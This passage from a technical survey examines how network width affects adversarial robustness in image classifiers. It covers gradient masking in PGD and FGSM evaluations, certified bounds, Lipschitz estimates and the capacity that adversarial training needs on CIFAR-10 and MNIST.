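Croce and Hein showed how the scale of the logits affects an attack on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD at an l-infinity budget of 0.031, on pixels from 0 to 1. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much lower robust accuracy without changing any of the network's decisions. Their DLR loss avoids the problem because it does not depend on the scale of the logits.

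Another solution is to rescale each image's logits by its own margin. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, multiply the logits by T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits, and treat Δ as a constant when computing the gradient. Every image then has a margin of T, whether its original margin was 5 or 110.

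An earlier version of this loss used T = 1. Yu and colleagues choose the T that makes the useful part of the gradient largest relative to the worst rounding error. For two classes, this means maximising T/(1 + e^T), which gives T ≈ 1.28. With more classes, the best value depends on all the logits, so they recompute it at every step. The choice of T made little difference in their comparisons, at most about 0.2 percentage points.

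Rescaling itself can matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues tested apparently the same defence at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (pixels from 0 to 1), with 100 steps of PGD for each loss. Its robust accuracy was 79.12% with cross-entropy, 45.10% with DLR and 40.12% with their own loss, compared with 39.77% under AutoAttack. For most of the other networks in their CIFAR-10 comparison, which were also trained to be robust, accuracy was one to three points lower with their loss than with cross-entropy.

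### Units that switch during the step

A ReLU unit with a negative input passes back no gradient. If the attack's step makes that input positive, the unit begins to affect the scores, but the gradient did not include its effect. Max pooling has a similar problem when a step changes which response is the largest. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's CIFAR-10 networks, an FGSM step at l-infinity 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units.

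Their repair computes scores with the original network but computes gradients with smoother functions in place of ReLU and max pooling. For ReLU, the substitute is a softplus, such as log(1 + e^{2u})/2 for an input u. At u = −0.1, ReLU has a slope of zero and this softplus has a slope of 0.45, so units that are close to switching on contribute to the gradient. For max pooling, the substitute is the fifth root of the sum of the fifth powers. If two responses are 1.0 and 0.9, max pooling sends the whole gradient to the first. The substitute also sends some to the second, about two thirds as much as to the first.

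This repair usually changed PGD results by a point or less. FGSM is more exposed to the problem because it takes only one step, while PGD can correct for a unit switching at its next step.

Lee and Chandrakasan trained a 28-layer wide residual network (WRN-28) with twice the original width on CIFAR-10 without weight decay. Its clean accuracy was 91.65%. At an l-infinity budget of 4/255, FGSM reduced accuracy to 21.90% and PGD reduced it to 0.02%. With the repairs for near-zero loss and for switching units, FGSM reduced it to 5.94%. One-step attacks can therefore make ordinarily trained networks look much more robust than they are. Mądry and colleagues based their claim that capacity alone helps on one-step attacks, so masking may have contributed to the gain they saw, although nobody has shown that it did in their networks.

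### Stopping too soon

In some networks the gradients are usable but the attack needs more steps. Lee and Chandrakasan produced this effect by multiplying the weight decay by ten every 40 epochs while training a WRN-28. After repairing the other two failures, they attacked the network with PGD at an l2 budget of 0.5. With five steps, it kept 7.11% accuracy, compared with 0.12% for a network trained without weight decay. With 100 steps, it kept less than 0.1%. An experimenter who stopped after five steps might have concluded that strong weight decay makes a network more robust.

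The simplest repair is to take more steps. A cheaper one is to start PGD where the gradient changes quickly. For a random direction d of length one and a small distance h,

Hd ≈ [∇L(x + hd) − ∇L(x)] / h,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The vector Hd tends to lean toward the direction of greatest curvature. Scaling it to length ε and adding it to the image gives a starting point for PGD, at a cost of two extra gradient computations. With five gradient computations in total, this start lowered the accuracy from 7.11% to 4.82%. A related method, which approximates the inverse of H, lowered it to 3.60%.

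### The width test with repaired attacks

For their width comparison, Lee and Chandrakasan trained networks with four convolutional and two fully connected layers on CIFAR-10. The narrowest had 8 channels in each of the first two convolutional layers, 16 in each of the next two, and 128 hidden units. The widest had 16 times as many channels and hidden units. The layer sizes imply that the number of weights rises from about 137,000 to 34.6 million. All the networks had the same weight decay, 5 × 10⁻⁴.

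Under plain PGD at an l2 budget of 1.0, the widest network looked 10.14 percentage points more robust than the narrowest. Repairing the attack for near-zero loss and switching units cut the gap to 0.41 points. The repaired attack applied several versions of PGD in turn and counted an image as robust only if all of them failed. Lee and Chandrakasan gave plain PGD an equal number of random starts, so the repaired attack was not stronger merely because it had more attempts.

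Another of their experiments shows how width increases the error. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when the attack targets the second most likely class. Widths are relative to the narrowest network in the width test.

| Attack and budget | Width 4, weight decay | Width 4, no weight decay | Width 16, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, l-infinity 4/255 | 4.48 | 8.71 | 19.48 |
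| PGD, l-infinity 4/255 | 0.19 | 0.87 | 4.51 |
| PGD, l2 0.5 | 0.57 | 2.84 | 15.29 |
| PGD, l2 1.0 | 2.14 | 3.79 | 19.62 |

Without weight decay, the network of width 16 thus appeared to keep at least 19.62% accuracy under plain PGD at l2 1.0, but nearly all of that was probably because the attack failed. It is still not known why wide networks have more of this problem, and Lee and Chandrakasan left the question to future work. Wide networks may fit the training images sooner and then have longer to enlarge their margins.

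The remaining gap of 0.41 points may be small only because accuracy cannot fall below zero. Lee and Chandrakasan reported the width test as differences from the narrowest network and did not give absolute accuracies for the two extremes, but their other results give a good idea of how low they were. The network of width 4 with the same weight decay kept 3.08% accuracy under the repaired attack at l-infinity 4/255. Changing all 3,072 values by 4/255 gives an l2 length of 0.87, so every perturbation within that budget is also within an l2 budget of 1.0. That network's true robust accuracy at l2 1.0 is therefore at most 3.08%.

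The repaired test shows that the 10-point lead was almost entirely false at this budget. It doesn't show that the narrow and wide networks have equally distant adversarial examples, because a budget of 1.0 exceeds the distance to an error for nearly every image, which makes a floor effect very likely. Lee and Chandrakasan also found that larger budgets exaggerated the advantage of width more than smaller ones did. They still concluded that wider networks were more accurate under attack, but by less than plain attacks suggested.

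### Removing weights from a large network

Pruning reduces the number of parameters. Lee and Chandrakasan trained a WRN-28 with ten times the original width on CIFAR-10. They then removed the smallest 25% of the remaining convolutional weights and trained the network for ten more epochs. They did this nine times, which left 7.5% of the weights. They ran the experiment with and without weight decay and tested the networks with PGD in the l2 norm.

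Without weight decay, pruning lowered accuracy by more than 25 points under plain PGD but by less than one point under the repaired attack. The dense network had looked robust mainly because its loss was almost zero, and pruning removed much of that effect. With weight decay, accuracy after pruning was 3.5 points higher under plain PGD but less than 0.4 points higher under the repaired attack. The extra training between rounds of pruning prolonged the weight decay, so the attack needed more steps.

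Plain PGD results could therefore have supported the claim that removing parameters from the same architecture harms robustness, or the claim that it helps. Results from the repaired attack support neither claim. Accuracy under the repaired attack is probably also too close to zero to show a difference, since a narrower WRN-28 without weight decay kept only 0.83% accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.3. Pruning might still change robustness at smaller budgets.

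### Wide networks under AutoAttack

Gradient masking does not explain every advantage of width, since the wide networks of Gupta and colleagues remained more robust than the narrower ones under AutoAttack. None of the six indicators from *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) showed a problem with the attacks on these networks.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Suggested repair |
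|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is exactly zero, or its computation returns an error | Replace the faulty component's derivative with an approximation |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, when the image moves by a random l2 distance of at most 0.001 | Average the loss over many small random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later image that fails | Keep the best image found |
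| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Take more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a substitute network but not the target | Include every part of the target in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on 100 test images per network, with budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for MNIST (pixels from 0 to 1). One network used defensive distillation, a training method that produces very large margins. The original attack left it with 95% robust accuracy and triggered the warning about unavailable gradients. An attack that targeted the logits directly left it with 1%. The optimisation warning appeared for an ensemble of networks that its designers had tested with only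 ten PGD steps. Using 100 steps lowered its robust accuracy from 48% to zero. An ordinarily trained wide residual network triggered no warning and had 0% robust accuracy.

The indicators could still miss the partial failure at a margin of 17. The gradient there is incomplete but not zero, so the first indicator stays inactive. If the loss stays flat, the optimisation looks finished. The attack without a budget might eventually succeed using the remaining gradient. Pintor and colleagues warned that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator is active. They also computed three of the indicators on only ten images per network. If 5% of images had a gradient of exactly zero, a random sample of ten would miss all of them about 60% of the time.

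AutoAttack is therefore better evidence than the absence of warnings. In the version that Gupta and colleagues describe, both PGD attacks use differences between logits rather than cross-entropy, so a near-zero loss can't make them fail. Errors in the gradient don't affect the gradient-free attack. Near-zero loss is unlikely to explain their result.

### Why the two studies differ

| Feature | Lee and Chandrakasan, width test | Gupta and colleagues |
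|---|---|---|
| Data | CIFAR-10 | MNIST for two architectures, CIFAR-10 for one |
| l2 budget on CIFAR-10 | 1.0 for the 0.41-point result | 0.01 to 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 × 10⁻⁴ for the convolutional network |
| Training | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs, keeping the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy |
| Strongest attack | Repaired PGD | AutoAttack |

The attack budget is the best-supported explanation. The 0.41-point figure was measured at a budget of 1.0, more than three times the largest that Gupta and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. At 1.0, the attack can cause an error on almost every image, so even a real lead at smaller budgets would disappear. Lee and Chandrakasan also found that larger budgets exaggerated the advantage more, which fits this explanation. It is still a conjecture that budget explains the whole difference, because neither study ran the other's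 attack on its own networks.

Weight decay clearly affects how badly a plain attack fails, but it is a weak explanation here because Lee and Chandrakasan used the same value in their width test as Gupta and colleagues used for their perceptron and residual network. The length of training might matter more, though this is conjecture, because ten times as many epochs give both margin growth and weight decay more time to act.

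The effect of checkpoint choice is also conjecture. Validation accuracy may peak at different epochs in narrow and wide networks, so the saved networks may have trained for different lengths of time. Their margins would then differ for reasons other than width. AutoAttack should still work with the larger margins, but the extra training could also change where the adversarial examples lie.

There is some direct evidence that the dataset matters. Lee and Chandrakasan repeated the width test on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Small and large networks differed by at most about 6 points on SVHN, compared with about 25 on CIFAR-10. In some cases the repaired attack even increased the difference. They did not run the width test on MNIST, so whether it behaves differently again is conjecture.

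The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Both found wide networks more robust at some budgets, even under a stronger attack than plain PGD. They disagree mainly about how much of the lead under plain PGD is real, and they measured it at budgets too far apart to settle that.

### Checks for a comparison of widths

Comparing widths requires a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits, or one that adjusts the scale for each image. Using two such losses is safer, because each can fail in different cases. Pintor and colleagues attacked a network that had an extra class for detecting attacks, and measured 20% robust accuracy with the DLR loss but 2% with cross-entropy. The network's scores were often almost equal, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

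The attack should use enough steps that adding more no longer lowers accuracy at any width. A wider network may need more steps than the narrowest one, so checking only the narrowest isn't enough. The number of random restarts should be chosen in the same way.

An attack that doesn't use gradients can reveal failures that remain even with a better loss. Yu and colleagues tested an adversarially trained MNIST network at l-infinity 0.3 (pixels from 0 to 1) and measured 86.59% robust accuracy with the best loss they tried, but 82.93% with AutoAttack. Testing with perturbations from another network takes less computation, but that network should be similar in width to the target. In Lee and Chandrakasan's experiments with PGD at l-infinity 4/255, the widest network had 62.82% accuracy on perturbations from the narrowest network and 28.70% on perturbations from a network half its width.

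Accuracy should be plotted over a range of attack budgets, including several small enough that every network's accuracy stays well above zero. The range should also include a budget large enough to turn any image plain grey. If a network still scores well above chance at that budget, the attack has failed.

Finally, each width needs several training runs with different random seeds. Gupta and colleagues reported results for one network at each width, whereas Borji averaged five. If robust accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the difference between one network at each of two widths has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, even if width has no effect. Averaging five runs at each width reduces this to about 1.3 points.

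## Certified error and Lipschitz estimates across widths

A failed attack proves little about a network's robustness, because a better attack may still succeed. Certificates and Lipschitz constants give evidence that does not depend on any attack. Wider networks usually do better on these measures too, but the gains in certified accuracy are small, and some of the effect of width comes from how the bounds work.

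### What a certificate proves

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no perturbation within the budget can change a network's answer. For an image with true class y, it computes an upper bound B_i on the logit difference z_i − z_y over the allowed region for each wrong class i. If all nine bounds are negative, the true class has the largest logit throughout the region, and the verifier certifies the image. Certified error is the share of test images without a certificate, including those the network misclassifies without any perturbation. No attack within the budget can cause a higher error.

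True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. An image without a certificate may still be safe. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which z_2 − z_1 never rises above −0.3, so the network always predicts class 1. A simple bounding method gives an upper bound of 0.6 for the same difference, so it cannot certify the input.

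An exact verifier removes this slack by splitting the problem into cases. A ReLU unit whose input could be positive or negative within the region has two cases, and the unit is linear in each. Twenty such units give about a million combinations. Practical programs use bounds to rule out most combinations, and usually stop working on an image after a time limit. A wide network can have more such units, so the verifier may certify fewer images because it runs out of time.

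### How a loose bound penalises width

Interval bound propagation, the simplest bounding method, computes a lower and an upper bound for each unit, layer by layer, and ignores any relationship between units. Suppose two hidden units both equal an input x that lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always zero, but the method gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it treats the two units as independent.

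More hidden units make this worse. In a linear network with two layers, input j affects output i through a sum with one term per hidden unit, W⁽²⁾_ik W⁽¹⁾_kj for unit k. The exact range depends on the absolute value of the sum, in which positive and negative terms largely cancel. The interval method adds up the absolute values of the terms, so nothing cancels. With n hidden units and random weights, the exact range grows roughly as √n and the interval range as n. Mao and colleagues call the ratio of the two the tightness and prove that, for Gaussian weights, its expected value is

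τ(n) = √π · Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n · Γ(n/2)) ≈ √(π / 2n),

where Γ is the gamma function and the expected value is the ratio of the two average ranges. Tightness is about 0.125 at width 100, 0.056 at 500 and 0.028 at 2,000. At width 500, the interval range is thus about 18 times too wide. For ReLU networks with two layers, the ratio is larger by a factor of about √2 but falls with width at the same rate.

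These figures describe untrained networks, and training can change them greatly. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at an l-infinity budget of 8/255 (pixels from 0 to 1), Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.007 after adversarial training with PGD and 0.977 after training on the interval bound itself. An interval certificate would be almost useless for the first network. The second network's bound is tight because training restricts the signs and sizes of its weights, but its clean accuracy is only 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for the first. Researchers who compare certificates across widths therefore usually train the networks for the certificate, and their results may not hold for networks trained normally.

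The interval method can also penalise narrow layers. If images vary in only a few directions, a narrow linear layer can pass on each image without loss, but it generally enlarges a box of images. Mao and colleagues show that preserving the box requires a layer as wide as the input. A wider network may therefore be certified on more images partly because it is easier to bound.

### MNIST at five widths

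*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) used a tighter bound, which is exact for linear layers and replaces each undecided ReLU unit with a triangle that contains every possible pair of input and output. If the unit's input lies between −1 and 1, for example, the triangle allows an output of up to 0.5 at input 0, where the real output is 0. Each undecided unit can add slack of this kind.

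Wong and colleagues trained networks to minimise a loss computed from the bound, at an l-infinity budget of 0.1 on MNIST with pixels from 0 to 1. At width factor k, a network has 4k filters in its first convolutional layer, 8k in its second and 128k hidden units. The parameter counts below are calculated from these layer sizes. The same calculation gives the 166,406 parameters that they list for another of their MNIST networks. The last column is certified error minus clean error.

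| Width factor | Parameters | Certified error | Clean error | Correct but not certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52,000 | 6.51% | 2.27% | 4.24% |
| 2 | 206,000 | 5.46% | 1.55% | 3.91% |
| 4 | 817,000 | 4.94% | 1.33% | 3.61% |
| 8 | 3.3 million | 4.79% | 1.32% | 3.47% |
| 16 | 13.0 million | 5.27% | 1.36% | 3.91% |

Certified error fell by 1.72 percentage points between factors 1 and 8. More than half of that, 0.95 points, was a fall in clean error. The last doubling, from factor 4 to factor 8, lowered certified error by only 0.15 points.

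Wong and colleagues attributed the rise in certified error at width factor 16 to overfitting. The difference from factor 8 is 48 of the 10,000 test images, and they reported one figure per width, with no repeated runs. In a separate test on a smaller network, training with the full bound instead of their faster random approximation lowered certified error from 4.99% to 4.48%, about as large a change as the last doubling of width produced. The rise could be due to overfitting, a harder optimisation problem or chance.

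Adding depth helped more than adding width and required far fewer parameters. A second series of networks had k convolutional layers with 8 filters followed by k with 16. Certified error was 5.28% at k = 1, 4.37% at k = 2 and 4.20% at k = 3, so the two deeper networks did better than all five networks in the width series. If the added layers are 3 × 3 convolutions, which Wong and colleagues used wherever a layer did not shrink the image, each increase in k adds about 2,900 parameters. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to certified error in these experiments.

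The certificates don't show which width is most robust. The error under the worst attack lies between 1.32% and 4.79% at factor 8, and between 1.36% and 5.27% at factor 16. These ranges overlap almost completely, and the range at factor 1 overlaps both. A strong attack on the same networks would have raised the lower ends of these ranges, but Wong and colleagues reported only certified results.

Training on the bound may also leave much of a wide network unused. It penalises large weights more heavily as the budget grows, and Wong and colleagues found that it typically drove many filters to exactly zero. Their results at larger budgets fit this explanation. They compared the 166,406-parameter network with a deeper and wider one of 1.97 million parameters. The larger network had lower certified error at a budget of 0.1 (3.67% against 4.99%), but at 0.3 its certified error was higher (45.66%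 against 43.10%), although its clean error was lower. On CIFAR-10, the ranking of similar networks also reversed between budgets of 2/255 and 8/255. Because depth changed along with width, these comparisons cannot show which caused the reversal.

### Wider networks and a stronger verifier

Mao and colleagues trained networks with three interval-based methods, then certified them with MN-BAB, a much more precise verifier that splits the problem into cases. A bound that is loose for wide networks can still affect training, but it affects the final measurement less.

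The standard network has seven layers, and the wider versions are four times wider for MNIST and twice as wide for CIFAR-10. IBP trains on intervals over the whole allowed region, SABR trains on intervals over a small part of it that an attack selects, and IBP-R uses intervals only as a penalty. All perturbation budgets are l-infinity, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and budget | Training | Certified accuracy, standard width | Certified accuracy, wider | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
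|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | IBP | 98.10% | 98.23% | +0.03 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | SABR | 98.20% | 98.32% | 0.00 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | IBP | 93.26% | 93.35% | +0.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | SABR | 93.38% | 93.85% | −0.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 55.85% | 56.18% | +0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP-R | 60.87% | 62.03% | +2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84% | 63.28% | +0.65 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.17% | 33.98% | +0.48 |
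| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 34.12% | 34.95% | +0.78 |

In Mao and colleagues' figures, the wider network had higher certified accuracy in eight of nine comparisons, by between 0.09 and 1.16 points. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, although they wrote that greater width improved certified accuracy in every setting. Most of the eight differences are too small to mean much individually, but their shared direction is better evidence.

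On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy again accounts for much of the gain. With IBP-R, the wider network classified 2.03 points more clean images correctly but gained only 1.16 points in certified accuracy, so the share of images it classified correctly without a certificate grew. That share also grew in two of the other four CIFAR-10 comparisons. With SABR on MNIST at 0.3, by contrast, certified accuracy rose while clean accuracy fell.

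Mao and colleagues tested a longer series of widths with IBP, from 0.5 to 16 times the standard width. Certified accuracy on the training images rose at every step, but by less and less. When they varied depth on CIFAR-10 instead, from 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy peaked at seven layers. They attribute the difference to the tightness of the IBP bounds. At the start of training, tightness falls exponentially with depth but only as 1/√n with width n. The benefit of depth that Wong and colleagues found on MNIST may therefore depend on their bound, or on their networks being shallow.

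### From a Lipschitz constant to a guaranteed distance

A Lipschitz constant also gives a certificate. Suppose that an l2 perturbation of length r can change the difference between any two logits by at most C·r. If an image has a logit margin of m, no perturbation shorter than

r = m / C

can change the predicted class. With a margin of 6 and a constant of 20, the guaranteed radius is 0.3. The linear approximation used earlier for the distance to an error divides the margin by the gradient at the image. Dividing by the steepest gradient anywhere turns that approximation into a guarantee, though often a very cautious one.

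Computing C exactly is impractical for most networks, so researchers estimate upper and lower bounds. Gupta and colleagues obtained an upper bound by multiplying the layers' constants. A fully connected layer contributes its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU contributes 1, and a residual block contributes 1 plus the constant of its correction. The product can be far too large because the direction one layer stretches most may be one the next layer shrinks. For example, if one layer triples the first coordinate and divides the second by three, and the next does the reverse, the two together leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the norms is 9.

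To get a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, Gupta and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 to each test image 100 times, computed the gradients of the differences between logits, and kept the largest. This lower bound cannot certify anything, since the gradient may be steeper at a point they did not sample. If the largest sampled gradient is 20 but the true constant is 40, the guaranteed radius in the example is 0.15, not the 0.3 calculated from the sampled gradient.

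Neither bound measures robustness without the margin, because rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant and the margins by the same factor. The constant also depends only on the network's steepest point, whereas robust accuracy depends on how close each test image is to an input the network misclassifies.

### Lipschitz estimates at different widths

The upper bound on the Lipschitz constant did not meaningfully decrease with size in any of the three architectures that Gupta and colleagues tested, and they considered it too loose to be informative. The lower bound matched their attack results for the MNIST perceptron and the CIFAR-10 residual network, where sizes with higher robust accuracy had lower estimated constants.

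They did not claim such a match for the MNIST convolutional network. An appendix plots both of the network's bounds against its size, but without numerical values or comment on the trend. This network also became more robust to AutoAttack as its width increased, so a smaller Lipschitz constant may not explain the gain in all three architectures. It was the only one trained with Adam and a weaker weight decay, which might have affected the scale of its logits. Gupta and colleagues describe extra parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a smooth fit.

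Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 at 15 widths, from 5 to 60 channels in the first layer, with four random seeds each. As width increased, the upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant both rose, peaked near the interpolation threshold and then fell. At this threshold a network has just enough parameters to fit its training data, here about one per training image. With 50,000 images, the threshold lies between width 11 (46,915 parameters) and width 12 (55,716). Test loss follows a similar curve, known as double descent.

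Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, found the same peak in both bounds for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, and in the upper bound for residual networks. The lower bound showed the same pattern when they computed it on validation images and random inputs instead of training images.

Widening a network may therefore make it less smooth if it starts very small, but smoother if it already fits its data. This need not conflict with Borji's MNIST results, in which even the smallest networks usually gained robustness from extra capacity, because a better fit can increase the margins faster than it increases the Lipschitz constant. The two experiments also used different data, since Khromov and Singh shuffled 10% of the training labels for their MNIST series, which makes the data harder to fit smoothly and usually makes the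 peak more pronounced.

Some evidence suggests that the lower bound is a better estimate of the true Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional problem small enough to check thoroughly, Khromov and Singh estimated the constant at 144 from a million points. The lower bound from 45 training points was 136, while the upper bound was 389. In deep networks the upper bound can exceed the true constant by many orders of magnitude, which may be why it showed a trend in Khromov and Singh's five-layer networks but not in the 18-layer residual network of Gupta and colleagues. Depth does not explain why the upper bound also showed no useful trend in the shallow perceptron.

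The length of training also affects the comparison. Khromov and Singh trained perceptrons with one hidden layer on MNIST1D, a dataset of digit-like signals with 40 values each. During training, the lower bound on the Lipschitz constant grew 63-fold at width 256 and 40-fold at width 65,536. In one run it rose from 9.9 at epoch 10,000 to 19.4 at epoch 50,000. In their width series, they stopped training most networks once the gradient of the training loss was very small. Gupta and colleagues instead chose checkpoints by validation accuracy, so their narrow and wide networks may be at different stages of this growth.

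## How much capacity adversarial training needs in small networks

Adversarial training needs more network capacity than ordinary training. On MNIST, some very small networks that classify clean digits well after ordinary training predict the same class for every image after training against PGD. Somewhat larger networks learn to resist the attack, but after a few doublings of width, robust test accuracy stops improving. On CIFAR-10, extra width can keep raising robust training accuracy while robust test accuracy falls slightly.

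### Separating boxes instead of points

To withstand an l-infinity attack, a classifier has to keep the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image on the right side of its decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues argued that this can require a much more complicated boundary than separating the unperturbed images does.

Data that a straight line can separate may need a more complex boundary once an attacker can move the points. With blue points at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and a red point at (2, 1), the line x − y = 0.5 separates the colours, since x − y is 0 at both blue points and 1 at the red one. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.5, the red point can move to (1.5, 1.5), which lies directly between the two blue points. Any straight line that has both blue points on one side also has (1.5, 1.5) on that side, so no straight line can separate the colours under this attack.

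The boxes still don't overlap, and the rule "red if |x − 2| is below 1" separates them, but this rule needs a larger network. A network with one hidden layer and a single ReLU unit can only produce a straight boundary. The rule takes two units, because |x − 2| = ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(2 − x).

When the attack budget is below 0.25, the original straight line withstands every attack. Between 0.25 and 1, the boundary has to bend. At 1, the boxes around (0, 0) and (2, 1) touch, and above 1 no classifier of any size can classify every point in them correctly.

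### Training each size against PGD

Mądry and colleagues retrained their series of MNIST networks on attacked digits, with an l-infinity budget of 0.3 on pixels from 0 to 1. Under PGD training, small networks predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks became accurate with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues attributed this to small networks having to sacrifice clean accuracy to gain any robustness. A constant prediction is the extreme case, since no attack can change it.

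Networks with more capacity had a lower loss on attacked training images, but this alone doesn't show how well they handle attacks on new images.

PGD training worked well in a network with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 hidden units. The training attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from a random start. It didn't use restarts because each image gets a new starting point each time it comes up in training. The network classified 98.8% of clean test digits correctly, 93.2% under the same 40-step attack, and at least 95.4% when the perturbations were computed on other networks. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the attacker's budget slightly exceeded the 0.3 used in training.

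### Why FGSM training fails at large budgets

Training against FGSM takes much less compute than training against PGD. But the networks that Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets had no resistance to PGD and did poorly on clean images. They identified the problem as label leaking, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had described in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* in 2016.

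The leak comes from the attacker's use of the true label. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and a linear score w·x that should be positive for the first class, FGSM adds −yε·sign(w). Every image of the first class therefore gets the same pattern, and every image of the second gets the opposite pattern. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a black background pixel either rises to 0.3 or, after clipping, stays at 0, so the pattern is easy to detect. A network can learn to classify images by the pattern instead of the digit. Clean images don't contain the pattern, which would explain the poor clean accuracy.

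The network can also learn a loss that rises and falls again within a single FGSM step, so that FGSM misses the peak. Suppose that moving a distance t in the FGSM direction changes the loss to 100·t·(0.3 − t). The loss rises at first, so the gradient at the clean image points in this direction. FGSM jumps to t = 0.3, where the loss is back to zero. PGD with steps of 0.01 climbs to about t = 0.15, where the loss is 2.25 and the network gives the true class a probability of only about 10%. FGSM training uses no examples from the middle of the path, so it does nothing to lower the loss there.

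Catastrophic overfitting is the later name for a sudden form of this failure. During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD rises for a while and then drops to nearly zero, often within an epoch or so, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. Label leaking overlaps with this failure but has a different remedy. Computing the attack with the network's own prediction instead of the true label stops the leak but doesn't prevent the loss from curving. It stops the leak because the perturbation then contains only information that the network could compute from the clean image.

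At small budgets, where FGSM and PGD find similar examples, Mądry and colleagues considered FGSM a reasonable attack to train against.

### Six widths on MNIST

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) gives exact accuracies for a similar series. Its networks started from the layer sizes of the main MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, all multiplied by a factor between 0.125 and 4. The same 40-step PGD attack at l-infinity 0.3 was used for training and testing. The weight counts below are calculated for the fully connected hidden layer, assuming that the convolutions keep the picture at 28 × 28.

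| Width factor | Filters and hidden units | Weights in hidden layer | Clean test accuracy, ordinary training | Clean test accuracy, PGD training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 4, 8, 128 | 50,000 | 98.8% | 97.0% | 86.9% | 87.1% |
| 0.25 | 8, 16, 256 | 201,000 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 16, 32, 512 | 803,000 | 99.2% | 98.9% | 97.9% | 95.2% |
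| 1 | 32, 64, 1,024 | 3.2 million | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 64, 128, 2,048 | 12.8 million | 99.4% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 128, 256, 4,096 | 51.4 million | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.8% | 94.9% |

The narrowest network is within 0.6 percentage points of the best after ordinary training, but about 8 points behind on attacked test images after PGD training. Robust test accuracy stops rising at factor 0.5, while robust training accuracy keeps rising towards 100%, and the gap between them grows from about zero to 4.9 points.

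The robust accuracies are probably a few percentage points too high, since attacking with more steps and restarts lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' main network by about four points. The differences of a few tenths of a point among the four widest networks therefore mean little.

Ding and colleagues also altered the MNIST images, then trained and tested new networks on each version. One version rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Others soften the digits by setting each pixel to the larger of its original value and the average of neighbouring pixels, which leaves more grey around the strokes.

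| Version of MNIST | Robust test accuracy, factor 0.125 | Robust test accuracy, factor 1 | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to 0 or 1 | 94.5% | 98.1% | 3.6 |
| Original | 87.1% | 95.1% | 8.0 |
| Smoothed over 3 × 3 pixels | 75.7% | 91.3% | 15.6 |
| Smoothed over 6 × 6 pixels | 59.3% | 87.6% | 28.3 |

People can still read the smoothed digits, and after ordinary training even the narrowest network classified 98.4% of the most smoothed version in the table correctly. Extra width is needed almost only for adversarial training, and how much is needed depends heavily on the pixel values. When pixels are rounded to 0 or 1, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 cannot raise a 0 above 0.3 or lower a 1 below 0.7, so a simple threshold restores the original digit, which it cannot do when pixels are grey.

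### Failure to represent or failure to train

A network that collapses to one class may be too small to represent anything better, or training may have missed a better solution. In *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Li and Li (2025) found the same collapse in small versions of LeNet, a convolutional network, on MNIST. Robust training accuracy was 11.70% at sizes 1, 4 (labelled 2 in their table) and 8. About 11.2% of MNIST training images show the digit 1, so this is close to the accuracy of a network that always predicts "1", whatever the attack budget.

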